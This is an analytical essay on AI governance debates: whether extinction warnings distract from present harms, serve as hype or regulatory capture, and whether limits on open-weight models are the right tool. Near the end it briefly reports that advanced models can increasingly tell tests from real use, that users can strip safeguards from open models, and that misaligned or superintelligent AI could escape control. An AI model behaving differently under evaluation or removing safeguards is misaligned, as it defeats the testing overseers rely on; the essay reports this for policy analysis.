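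The forum analyst examined research money by comparing grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, which both support AI ethics organisations. Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League about $110,000 a year in its 2021 grant and about $440,000 a year in its August 2023 grant. Grants to Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations take months to decide on a grant, so these figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a slow decline.

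Loi and colleagues point to much larger sums on the other side. Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The imbalance is real, but this spending displaced work on present harms only if the money would otherwise have gone there, and a funder that worries about catastrophes might have spent it on pandemics instead. The critics have a stronger case about public money. British and Canadian government institutes help pay for the Alignment Project, another of AlgorithmWatch's examples, and a government could have spent its share on enforcing discrimination law.

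Lawmakers kept working on present harms after the letters of 2023. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, deepfakes, electoral interference and the disclosure of AI content. Most bills never become law, so these are better evidence that lawmakers were interested in present harms than that they protected people from them. In Britain, a House of Lords committee adopted the distraction argument. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee said that apocalyptic fears are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

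The best evidence that extinction talk displaced discussion of present harms comes from the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Civil-society groups criticised its narrow agenda in an open letter, and three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk. The forum analyst accepted this as some evidence of crowding out, but thought that an international summit had good reason to focus on risks that no country can manage alone, just as environmental summits discuss climate change instead of litter.

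The analyst was less convinced by another environmental comparison, the retort that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from habitat loss. Almost everyone who cares about present environmental damage also believes in the long-term danger, so there is little to quarrel over, whereas the two sides in AI disagree about whether the danger exists. Concern about climate change may even have drawn some attention away from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Exposure to dirty air has fallen in rich countries during the years of climate politics, but it might have fallen faster without the focus on climate.

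### The philosophers' rebuttal and AlgorithmWatch's reply

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the first premise of the distraction argument is that extinction talk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they ask for self-regulation, lets companies keep discussion on the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet. The second premise is that these effects, if they occur, distract from present harms. Torben Swoboda and his six co-authors reject both premises. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

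Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and his co-authors think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. Companies also respond to present scandals when their brands suffer, as Google did in 2024 when it withdrew an image generator that had produced historically inaccurate pictures. A company that frightened politicians on purpose would risk more regulation. Politicians have also attended to present harms, as in Biden's executive order and California's laws on deepfakes. Swoboda and his co-authors concede "some" distraction, because the two kinds of risk can call for different work. Removing prejudice from training data, for example, might do nothing against an uncontrollable system.

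Their rebuttal works against a critic who claims all four effects, but a critic need only show that officials have limited time and spend more of it on extinction than they otherwise would. Swoboda and his co-authors rely largely on the same forum analysis for evidence on that simpler claim, so their conclusion adds little independent support to the analysis.

In a stronger reply from AlgorithmWatch, Loi and colleagues accept that work on present accountability and long-term safety could in theory inform each other. They argue that this cooperation breaks down when one side measures both kinds of harm by expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion future people. Its expected value is a million lives, which is more than the expected value of almost any law on hiring software, even though nobody can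 check the probability. The method also allows any right to be outweighed by large enough benefits elsewhere. Loi and colleagues write that "one framework is designed to override the other", because anyone who uses expected value this way will put extinction first whenever the two compete.

The Zurich experiments do not test this reply, because it concerns people who set priorities by calculation, not the newspaper-reading public. As an example of these people's influence, Loi and colleagues cite a fellow whom an Open Philanthropy programme placed with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of the four senators who led the Senate's AI forums. The placement is evidence of access, but Loi and colleagues name no present harm that Heinrich neglected because of it.

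Their reply also applies to only some existential-risk advocates. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument but no longer likes using it in public, because it is simpler to say that everyone alive could die within years. Anyone who believes that can justify worrying without invoking a trillion future people. They disagree with skeptics about how likely the danger is, so invoking future people will not persuade the skeptics.

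Two philosophers who want the fields to merge also support the critics' view of institutions. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found that influential researchers often define AI safety as the prevention of catastrophes by future systems. The philosophers argue that such definitions help determine whom governments treat as experts. If a ministry asks for advice on "AI safety" and the field leaves out bias and privacy, it may not invite specialists on those subjects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't measure how often this happens. They propose counting all work that reduces harm from AI as safety research and bringing both groups into political discussions.

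That remedy is easier to accept if present harms can also contribute to a catastrophe, as *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues. Loi and colleagues describe one way this could happen, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, a weak democracy coordinates badly, and society then fails to deal with threats to its survival. They admit that more research is needed on whether longtermists neglect such causal chains, but anyone who finds this one plausible has a reason to support regulating present harms for the sake of the future too.

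### From a priority to a vote against a bill

People who think present harms deserve priority have a reason to ask for laws on those harms. To oppose a frontier AI bill on that basis, they must also assume that a bill should fail if it omits present harms. Representative Zoe Lofgren relies on that assumption in her letter against California's SB 1047.

Opposing an AI law because it leaves out other harms is untenable as a general rule, since every AI law omits most of the harms that AI does. Colorado's act on discrimination did not cover deepfakes, for example, and a law on deepfakes does not help a tenant rejected by a scoring program. A legislator who applied the rule consistently would have to vote against the laws that ethics critics want.

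A narrower version of the objection is more reasonable. It holds that a bill that omits present harms should fail if passing it would make protection against those harms less likely, which could happen if a legislature has time for only one AI law. In 2024, California's legislature had time for both kinds. It passed a bill on catastrophic risk, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, which he signed. The veto did nothing to strengthen the bills he signed. One state in one year can't show what would happen in a legislature as slow as Congress, but an opponent who makes this objection should be able to name the bill that would be displaced.

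Preemption is a better reason. If Congress passed duties for frontier models and in the same act overrode state laws on discrimination, people would lose protection they already had. An ethics critic would be right to oppose such an act, but her complaint would be about the preemption clause, and she could ask Congress to remove it and keep the duties. Politicians who had passed a frontier law might also claim to have dealt with AI and refuse to do more. One test would be to look for a legislator who rejected a bill on present harms for this reason.

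Ethics critics often make the distraction argument without the further premise needed to turn it against a frontier bill. Loi and colleagues complain about the attention given to superintelligence "while highly capable models already demand urgent governance", and they also want "robust guardrails for the uncertain future". An opponent who quoted them against such a bill would have to supply the missing premise. He would also look more sincere if he supported a law on the harms he says the bill omits.

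Whittaker's remark is more useful to an opponent of regulation. If the danger is a ghost story, a frontier bill imposes costs and prevents nothing, and he doesn't have to argue about priorities. But this argument depends on denying the risk, and technical sceptics such as Yann LeCun also deny it, with more authority among engineers. Häggström recalls that LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued on the same side in a public debate in June 2023 over whether AI is an existential threat. He counts LeCun as an opponent on whether AI companies should have to proceed with caution, and regards the ethics and safety camps as natural allies on that question.

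## The claims that extinction talk is hype and serves large companies

Meredith Whittaker called the danger from AI a ghost story, yet the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement about it. Ethics critics explain this in two ways. The hype argument is that a warning of extinction exaggerates what AI can do and so advertises it. The capture argument is that leading companies promote fear to obtain rules that favour them. Speakers often treat the two as one argument, but a person can accept either without the other, because the first is about what a company's product can do and the second is about what a law would do to its competitors.

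### Doom as advertising

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He wrote that company press offices promise an invention will transform society, and some critics accept the promise but predict that the transformation will be terrible. His examples included self-driving cars, genetic engineering, blockchain and AI. He blamed journalists and academics, who since at least the 1990s had won grants for studying the risks of one "emerging technology" after another. A blogger who quotes him at length in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* had seen the same habit in debates about online courses and digital badges, and now sees it in those about AI.

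Vinsel addressed his criticism to researchers rather than legislators. *Start Where the Pain Is*, from the National Education Policy Center at the University of Colorado, summarises a 2024 piece in which he complained that progressive academics denounce the harms of technology in public and then study fashionable inventions that hardly anyone uses yet. His complaint can also apply to ethics critics, because a scholar who accepts a vendor's claim that its software can read a job applicant's character, and then warns that this is dangerous, advertises the software.

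Bender and Hanna avoid this mistake in *The AI Con* (2025) by denying that the products work as advertised. They regard "AI" as largely a marketing term, and they see boosters and doomers as alike because both expect an enormously powerful machine. They encourage readers to refuse these products and ridicule the claims made for them. They also want laws that protect workers and personal data and require companies to be open about their systems.

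Critics who use the hype argument against existential-risk advocates reason roughly as follows. Saying that AI could kill everyone implies that it is, or soon will be, extremely powerful. That is false, but investors, customers and politicians believe the warning and reward AI companies with money and deference. Legislators should therefore ignore the warning and write rules for the software that exists.

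A warning of extinction does imply that AI is very powerful, which the critics deny. A warning can be true even if a company profits from it, so the critics have to show separately that AI is too weak to be that dangerous. Bender's account of language models as working without reference to meaning doesn't show this, because a system can do damage without understanding anything. Her own paper gives the example of a mistranslated greeting that led to a man's arrest. Models have also improved greatly since 2021, so a low estimate of their abilities needs new evidence with each generation.

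The early history of the industry gives some support to the claim that the warnings bring in money. Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written with Gebru, argues in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) that nobody did more to start the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) than the people who now fear it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who wants an international treaty to shut down the largest data centres, co-founded the Singularity Summit, a conference, in 2006. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010. Hassabis then asked another of the conference's founders, the investor Peter Thiel, for money, and Thiel offered $1.85 million to start DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype whom Yudkowsky's blog posts had convinced of the danger, invested in DeepMind a year later and went on to lead a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. Sam Altman of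 OpenAI has said that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI".

This history supports half of Vinsel's definition. Talk of extinction did feed enthusiasm for AI among founders and early investors. But Yudkowsky was running a mailing list on the subject in 2001, when there were no AGI companies whose claims he could have repeated, so in this case the warnings came before the advertising. Torres's examples also don't cover ordinary customers, and nobody has shown that a bank or a hospital bought a chatbot because of warnings that AI might end the world.

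Opponents of regulation have made the hype argument too. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his venture capital firm published in June, Marc Andreessen (2023) asked why people who say they fear AI keep building and funding it. He answered with a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann about Robert Oppenheimer's remorse over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Andreessen took the idea from von Neumann and does not mention Bender or Gebru.

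Andreessen shares the critics' suspicion of people who warn about their own products, but he could not have used their whole argument because he has a much higher opinion of the products. The critics say that companies oversell AI, whereas he promises every child an "infinitely patient" tutor and calls AI possibly the best thing that civilization has created. On extinction, he writes that AI will not come alive any more than a toaster will. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay, complained that Andreessen gives AI human virtues when he describes its benefits but treats it as mere code when he turns to its dangers.

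### Who gains from a licence

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the developers of the most capable models. Critics quickly asked who could get a licence. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher known for her work on auditing AI systems, said that only some companies could comply, and that licensing therefore "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further".

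She reasons that testing, paperwork and lawyers cost about the same for a small company as for a large one, so they burden the small one more. According to the capture argument, the large companies know this and frighten legislators to get such a rule. Raji was objecting to licensing, and her objection is compatible with other binding rules, such as the independent audits she has long recommended.

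Whether the cost argument holds depends on the rule. A startup that trains a small model would have no duties under the FRONTIER Act, and a company that can afford to cross the act's computing threshold can probably afford an auditor. The rules could still hurt a small company if they led a large developer to stop giving away a model that the small company's product relied on. That is a reason to examine how a bill treats open models, but it doesn't mean that every duty on the largest developers benefits them.

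The companies' conduct also fits poorly with the accusation. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which they might have welcomed if limits on frontier models protected them from competition. Anthropic has been friendlier to such laws, so the accusation is more plausible against it. But a company's support for a rule is not in itself evidence that the rule would keep competitors out, or that the company invented a danger to get it.

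Opponents of regulation could have learned about regulatory capture from economists, without the ethics critics. George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry as a rule acquires the regulation that governs it, and that officials design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. Those benefits included control over the entry of new competitors, as in his example of occupational licensing. Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists followed in 1983. Economists of this school usually concluded that governments should regulate less, which is also what the deregulatory opponents want. The ethics critics call for different rules, so a lobbyist would have to drop their conclusion to use their argument, but could use the economists' argument unchanged.

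Andreessen credits the theory to "economists" and applies it to AI. In his account, the Baptists are the people who sincerely believe AI could cause extinction, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". As a precedent, he cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted it to end the problem of banks that were "too big to fail", but Andreessen says that the big banks took control of it and then grew much larger. Shin (2023) reported that he wrote the essay because, in his view, a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. Fortune (2023) noted that July that he had repeated the comparison with Prohibition on one of his firm's podcasts.

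Andreessen includes ethics critics among the people he attacks. He lists the "AI ethicist" beside the "AI safety expert" as members of a profession that is "paid to be doomers". He describes worry about hate speech and algorithmic bias as a newer variety of doom, and efforts to reduce them as the work of "thought police". Under his plan, companies of every size would build AI as fast as they could, and open-source AI would face no regulatory barriers. Like the critics, he suspects large companies of wanting a cartel, but he did not borrow their wording or rely on their authority.

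David Sacks made the accusation while working in the White House. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. 404 Media quotes him calling today's AI "a real and mysterious creature". Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

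The 2023 joint reply to the pause letter had also used the word "fearmongering", but the word is far too common to show that Sacks had read the reply. According to Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, Sacks's post quoted Clark's essay, and "regulatory capture" is a standard term in economics. Sacks and the critics also wanted different things. He was complaining that the states were regulating too much, while the critics rely on state laws for most of the protection Americans have against discrimination and deepfakes.

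Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the charge and presented his position as close to Vice-President JD Vance's. The investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan (2025), *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). In the essay that provoked Sacks, Clark had asked AI companies to be transparent about what they are building and to listen to people's concerns. A startup could meet such requests for much less than the price of a licence. Sacks may well be right that Anthropic encouraged state legislators, but he would need to identify a law that shuts startups out before calling the result regulatory capture.

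The general worry about regulatory capture is reasonable. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, a 2025 paper in *AI & Society* argues that safety regulation is particularly easy for powerful companies to exploit, and describes the injustices that could follow. Existential-risk advocates have as much reason to fear this as anyone, because a captured regulator would probably let the leading companies take the risks that worry them. The capture argument therefore holds up only as a warning about how legislators design rules. Raji's criticism would be justified for a licensing board full of people from the leading laboratories, but probably not for a duty to report accidents.

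### The attack on effective altruism

Some critics attack the people who fund warnings of extinction rather than the warnings themselves. Effective altruists try to give their money and time where they will do the most good, and several of the movement's richest donors have decided that this includes preventing an AI catastrophe. One of them, Sam Bankman-Fried, was ruined in November 2022 when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in a fraud. Later that month, Gebru argued in a Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, that the movement's influence on AI research was creating a race to develop harmful systems.

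Gebru was therefore early with this attack, but anyone who read the financial news in November 2022 could have come up with it. Andreessen's 2023 essay calls the belief in AI risk a "cult" and names Bankman-Fried among its wealthy donors. For that point he links to a Fortune article of 15 November 2022, published about two weeks before Gebru's essay.

In October 2023 the attack reached a larger audience in Washington. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico suggested that the network might be "boxing out other worries", which is the distraction argument, and benefiting leading AI companies that had ties to it, which is the capture argument. This time the sources included an ethics critic, Raji,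 who told Politico that Open Philanthropy favoured licensing because it would secure the position of a few rich companies in the funder's own network. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that the Horizon Institute, which places the fellows, was separate from Open Philanthropy, and he rejected the idea that the funder had a say in choosing them.

Other outlets repeated the story. The finance and politics blog Naked Capitalism, in *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), said it deserved more attention. The New American, a conservative magazine, retold it and included Raji's argument about licensing, with her name. This is the clearest documented example of uptake in this strand, because a right-wing publication used the words of a researcher who wants AI companies to face independent scrutiny. But a magazine article does not show an effect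 on votes in Congress, and the magazine repeated an objection to only one kind of rule.

Later coverage focused more on the movement's influence than on monopolies. A second Politico report, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, described a "small army" of effective altruists dominating the government's approach to AI, and mentioned observers who regard the movement as a doomsday cult. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* pointed out that many effective altruists support limits on selling advanced chips to China. A reader could object to either kind of influence without having heard of algorithmic bias.

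By November 2025 the attack had reached the White House. Sacks claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI at a cost of about $1 billion. According to Fortune (2025), he cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium and has traced much of their money to a small circle of donors. She objects to the campaign for strict rules on advanced AI, but that is different from asking for rules on present harms and does not make her an ethics critic. Sacks therefore was not citing an ethics critic, as Politico had in 2023. Ethics critics would also have disliked his conclusion, since they think that people distrust AI because of what companies do with it.

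Torres came closer than Gebru or Raji to writing something Sacks could have quoted. The Salon article concludes that governments should stop listening to effective altruists and "let someone else have the mic". But the history Torres tells is not evidence that AGI would be safe, because people who helped start a dangerous race can still be right that it is dangerous. Torres agrees that the race poses many dangers and would like it to stop, so an official who used the article's conclusion to defend the race would be reversing its purpose.

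Ethics critics also attacked the philosophy of those who oppose AI regulation. Molly White, a writer best known for criticizing cryptocurrency, argued in *Effective obfuscation* that effective altruism and effective accelerationism, the movement for building AI as fast as possible, are equally harmful. She wrote that both assume AGI is near and leave little room to discuss badly paid data workers, biased algorithms and the rights of artists. She criticized Andreessen, an accelerationist, as much as she did Yudkowsky.

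Some of the industry's defenders returned the critics' hostility. With Torres, Gebru had developed the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping futurist ideologies, among them transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. She said in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that she was mainly interested in the movement's connection with eugenics. *Robots are Racist*, published by the technology industry newsletter Pirate Wires, ridiculed this account. It accused her of lying when she said that men who had spent their careers warning of AGI were obsessed with building it. Pirate Wires had no sympathy for Gebru and sided with the existential-risk advocates against her. That would be strange if she had been supplying the industry's defenders with arguments.

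### The reverse charge

Some ethics critics reply that extinction talk, not their criticism of it, helped the industry. Geoff Mulgan, a former head of policy for the British prime minister Tony Blair, develops this charge in *The AI distraction machine* (Mulgan, 2026). Mulgan says technology executives have created a problem for themselves. To raise money, they must say that AI will transform the world, but if that is true, voters may reasonably conclude that private companies shouldn't be in charge of it. He thinks executives escape this problem by constantly talking about risk while preventing anyone from acting on it.

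He lists seven tactics that he says companies use. They pay for ethics centres and safety testing as substitutes for law, and every few years they issue vague statements about existential risk, which fill the media and divert politicians from facial recognition and copyright. They also describe AI as a kind of magic, call for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private, and place their own people in government. If a country resists, they threaten to withdraw investment. Above all, they block any institution that could challenge them. His early example of an empty statement is the open letter that followed a 2015 meeting of AI researchers and investors in Puerto Rico and asked for more research into making AI safe and beneficial.

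Mulgan has good evidence that the companies lobby. He counts around 3,500 people lobbying on AI in Washington and estimates that the industry spent over $40 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. OpenAI fits his description of companies that ask for regulation in public and resist it in private, since it tried to soften the EU AI Act while Altman was warning of catastrophe. But Mulgan does not show that the warnings made the lobbying more successful.

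Mulgan's account also conflicts with the capture argument. If companies spread fear to get binding rules that keep out competitors, they aren't spreading it to avoid binding rules. A company could want a licence in one country and a voluntary code in another, but then each accusation needs its own law as evidence. Sacks blamed Anthropic for too many state laws, while Mulgan blames the industry for too few laws of any kind. They can't both be right about the effect of extinction talk in the same legislature.

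Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger whose readers include many effective altruists, calls all of these stories "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He argues that AI experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the executives who issue the warnings held the same views before they had companies, and that such a plot would be incredibly stupid.

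He cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He also points to people who gave up money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

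This evidence makes it very unlikely that companies invented the fear. It doesn't quite show that outsiders are "just as concerned", because Alexander gives no comparable figure for people who work at AI companies. He also counts Geoffrey Hinton as independent, although Hinton worked at Google until 2023. But Hinton resigned before he began campaigning, so he is a poor example of someone spreading fear for an employer.

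Alexander's strongest example among the executives is Amodei. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in the technology industry, Amodei took part in a long recorded discussion with Yudkowsky about how to deal with dangerous AI. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he mainly worked on safety and hoped that competing AI organisations could be made to cooperate. The same year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to the question of how to raise more money and win.

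Torres cites Altman's remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", made in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, as proof of hypocrisy. Alexander treats such early remarks as proof of sincerity. He has the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether executives made up the danger to win customers or favourable laws. That claim is false at least for Amodei, who could not have been protecting a company that he would found eight years later.

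But the story about Brockman shows that sincere fear and commercial ambition can exist in the same company, and Alexander himself says that Brockman's faction usually won. An executive's honest belief can still be convenient for his company. Kayser-Bril's version of the reverse charge, written for AlgorithmWatch, relies on this possibility. He doubts that the executives secretly agreed on a strategy, and thinks it more likely that they noticed how powerful the idea of existential risk was and used it. Alexander's evidence about 2013 does not rule out that explanation.

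Kayser-Bril's main example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. He writes that official European and American documents from before 2023, such as a 2021 Commission paper, never listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 von der Leyen repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction, and seconds later she praised the "voluntary rules" that the big American companies had drawn up. Some months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. He wrongly says that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the statement, which they had only signed.

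The speech does show that a powerful official accepted both the warning and the companies' preferred remedy. To show that the warning also weakened the AI Act, Kayser-Bril would have to separate the warning's effect from the effect of the industry's heavy lobbying in Brussels. Anyone who accuses the ethics critics faces the same difficulty. In both cases, somebody said something convenient for the companies, and the companies later got part of what they wanted.

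## The claim that limits on models are the wrong tool

The wrong-tool argument holds that rules should govern how AI is used and strengthen defences, not restrict the models themselves. Anyone who accepts it has a reason to oppose some limits on frontier models. By contrast, a legislator can believe that extinction talk is distracting, exaggerated and convenient for large companies, and still vote for a bill on the most capable models because she thinks it would prevent cyberattacks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists known for their newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, have made the fullest case for the wrong-tool argument.

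Much of the argument is about open weights. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its output. Some companies keep them secret and sell access to the model, while others, such as Meta and the French company Mistral, have published them. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model, adapt it and remove its safeguards. The developer can't see what that person does with the model and can't take it back. The Center for AI Policy, a group worried about catastrophic risk, therefore asked the US government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available in its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024).

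### Safety and context

Narayanan and Kapoor object that a model usually lacks the information it would need to prevent misuse. Their March 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil, *AI safety is not a model property*, gives the example of phishing emails, which lure people to a malicious web page. The email may mention only a deadline and a link, as thousands of honest messages do. The harmful part is the web page, which is not in the model's input. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary laboratory biology.

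They conclude that defenders should work mainly at the places where attackers use a model's output. Against phishing, that means using email scanners and lists of blocked websites. They also criticise policymakers for settling "rather arbitrarily" on 10^26 operations as the point at which a model becomes risky enough to regulate. The FRONTIER Act later used the same threshold.

The essay is more moderate than its title. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for child sexual abuse material and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised, and they don't think safety training is useless. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to blanket statements and argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. The two sides differ mainly over how often safety measures belong in the model.

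The phishing example is also weaker for AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. An agent that picks the victim, writes the email and uses the stolen password has more context about the attack than a model that only writes the email.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about context, it doesn't follow that governments should let companies publish any model they like. If nobody can make a very capable model refuse to help criminals, that could just as well be a reason to keep criminals from getting it. Opponents of limits on release also have to show that publishing the weights adds little to what criminals can already do, or that the limits would fail or do more harm than good.

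### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to measure how much risk publishing a model's weights adds. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and image generators. They define marginal risk as the extra risk of deliberate misuse that open models create beyond closed models or older technology, such as web search. If a chatbot gives a terrorist accurate facts about a virus that he could have found online, the marginal risk of those facts is close to zero.

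Their method has six steps. They applied it to fake sexual images of real people as follows:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out. Here the culprits are individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, who alter pictures of acquaintances and public figures.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People have long used Photoshop for this, and a Telegram bot built on earlier techniques produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
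3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. People can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and others can then use it without any skill with Photoshop. They can also easily get around its safeguards. Several real cases had already done clear harm.
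5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. Many of the models run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so nobody can stop them from spreading. Authorities can still act against versions made specially for such images, and against the images themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have strong safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already released, and encrypted platforms will hide some of the results.

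Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was considerable. They concluded that it was low for software that searches automatically for security flaws. Attackers already had "fuzzers", programs that feed unusual inputs to other software until it fails, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find flaws. Defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws first. In reaching this conclusion, the researchers assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

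The paper found a considerable risk from open image models but did not recommend banning them. It favoured measures against distributing the images and the specialised versions of the models. A high marginal risk alone therefore doesn't justify limiting the release of weights, because someone still has to show that the limit would work better than other defences.

They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show an increased risk. In politics, "nobody has shown that open models are dangerous" can easily turn into "open models are safe". The co-authors acknowledge that their method cannot weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and doesn't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. A footnote also excludes scenarios in which AI takes over, so an opponent who cites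 the paper against a bill meant to prevent a takeover is relying on an analysis that doesn't cover that risk.

The result also depends on what each model is compared with. Suppose that each new open model helps an attacker slightly more than the one before. If officials compare each model only with its predecessor, every release will have a low marginal risk, although ten releases together may have helped the attacker a great deal. Kapoor and colleagues allow for other comparisons, but their method doesn't prevent this mistake.

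The idea has remained in use as models have improved. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing an open model with existing tools and closed models, and notes that most evaluations still don't do this systematically. But it warns that a comparison at the time of release can't determine how much harm will follow, partly because users can weaken safeguards later and the most advanced models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. It therefore calls for the strictest testing, outside audits and continued monitoring when an open model would surpass the best closed ones.

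### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor make the rest of their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, a speculative risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is.

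They use the term "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build models, bans on open weights and export controls on chips. They object that many organisations already know how to build capable models and the cost keeps falling, so a government would need increasingly harsh measures to enforce the limits. They also think nonproliferation makes society more fragile. If a few companies supply everyone, a flaw in one model affects every product built on it, and a single theft of weights can defeat the whole policy.

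They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit damage whatever its source. For bioweapons, this includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling dangerous materials. For cyberattacks, it includes paying people who report flaws and helping defenders use AI. These measures would also work against an attacker who used no AI, and some would help against a misaligned system.

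They propose several binding rules, including transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of harmful incidents, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and taxes on AI companies to support journalism and the arts. In the 2024 essay they also suggested that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to monitor and report misuse. They think discrimination, job losses, surveillance and the concentration of power matter far more than extinction if AI is a normal technology. That puts them among the ethics critics, although they are warier of broad rules than the AI Now Institute. For example, they object to laws that label all of hiring or insurance "high-risk", because software that only reads scanned forms could get the same label as software that rejects applicants.

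Some of these rules would count as limits on frontier models. The restrictions Narayanan and Kapoor oppose are those on building or releasing models. The FRONTIER Act, with its transparency, audits and incident reports, is much closer to the rules they favour than to a ban on open weights. An opponent who quoted them against the act would have to leave out much of what they propose.

Their position is least convincing where it recommends more open releases. They want policymakers to prefer measures that do no harm even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. But they admit that open releases, which they support for the sake of competition and defence, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. But changing course would only affect future models, because a government can't recall those already published, as Kapoor's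 own paper on open models emphasises.

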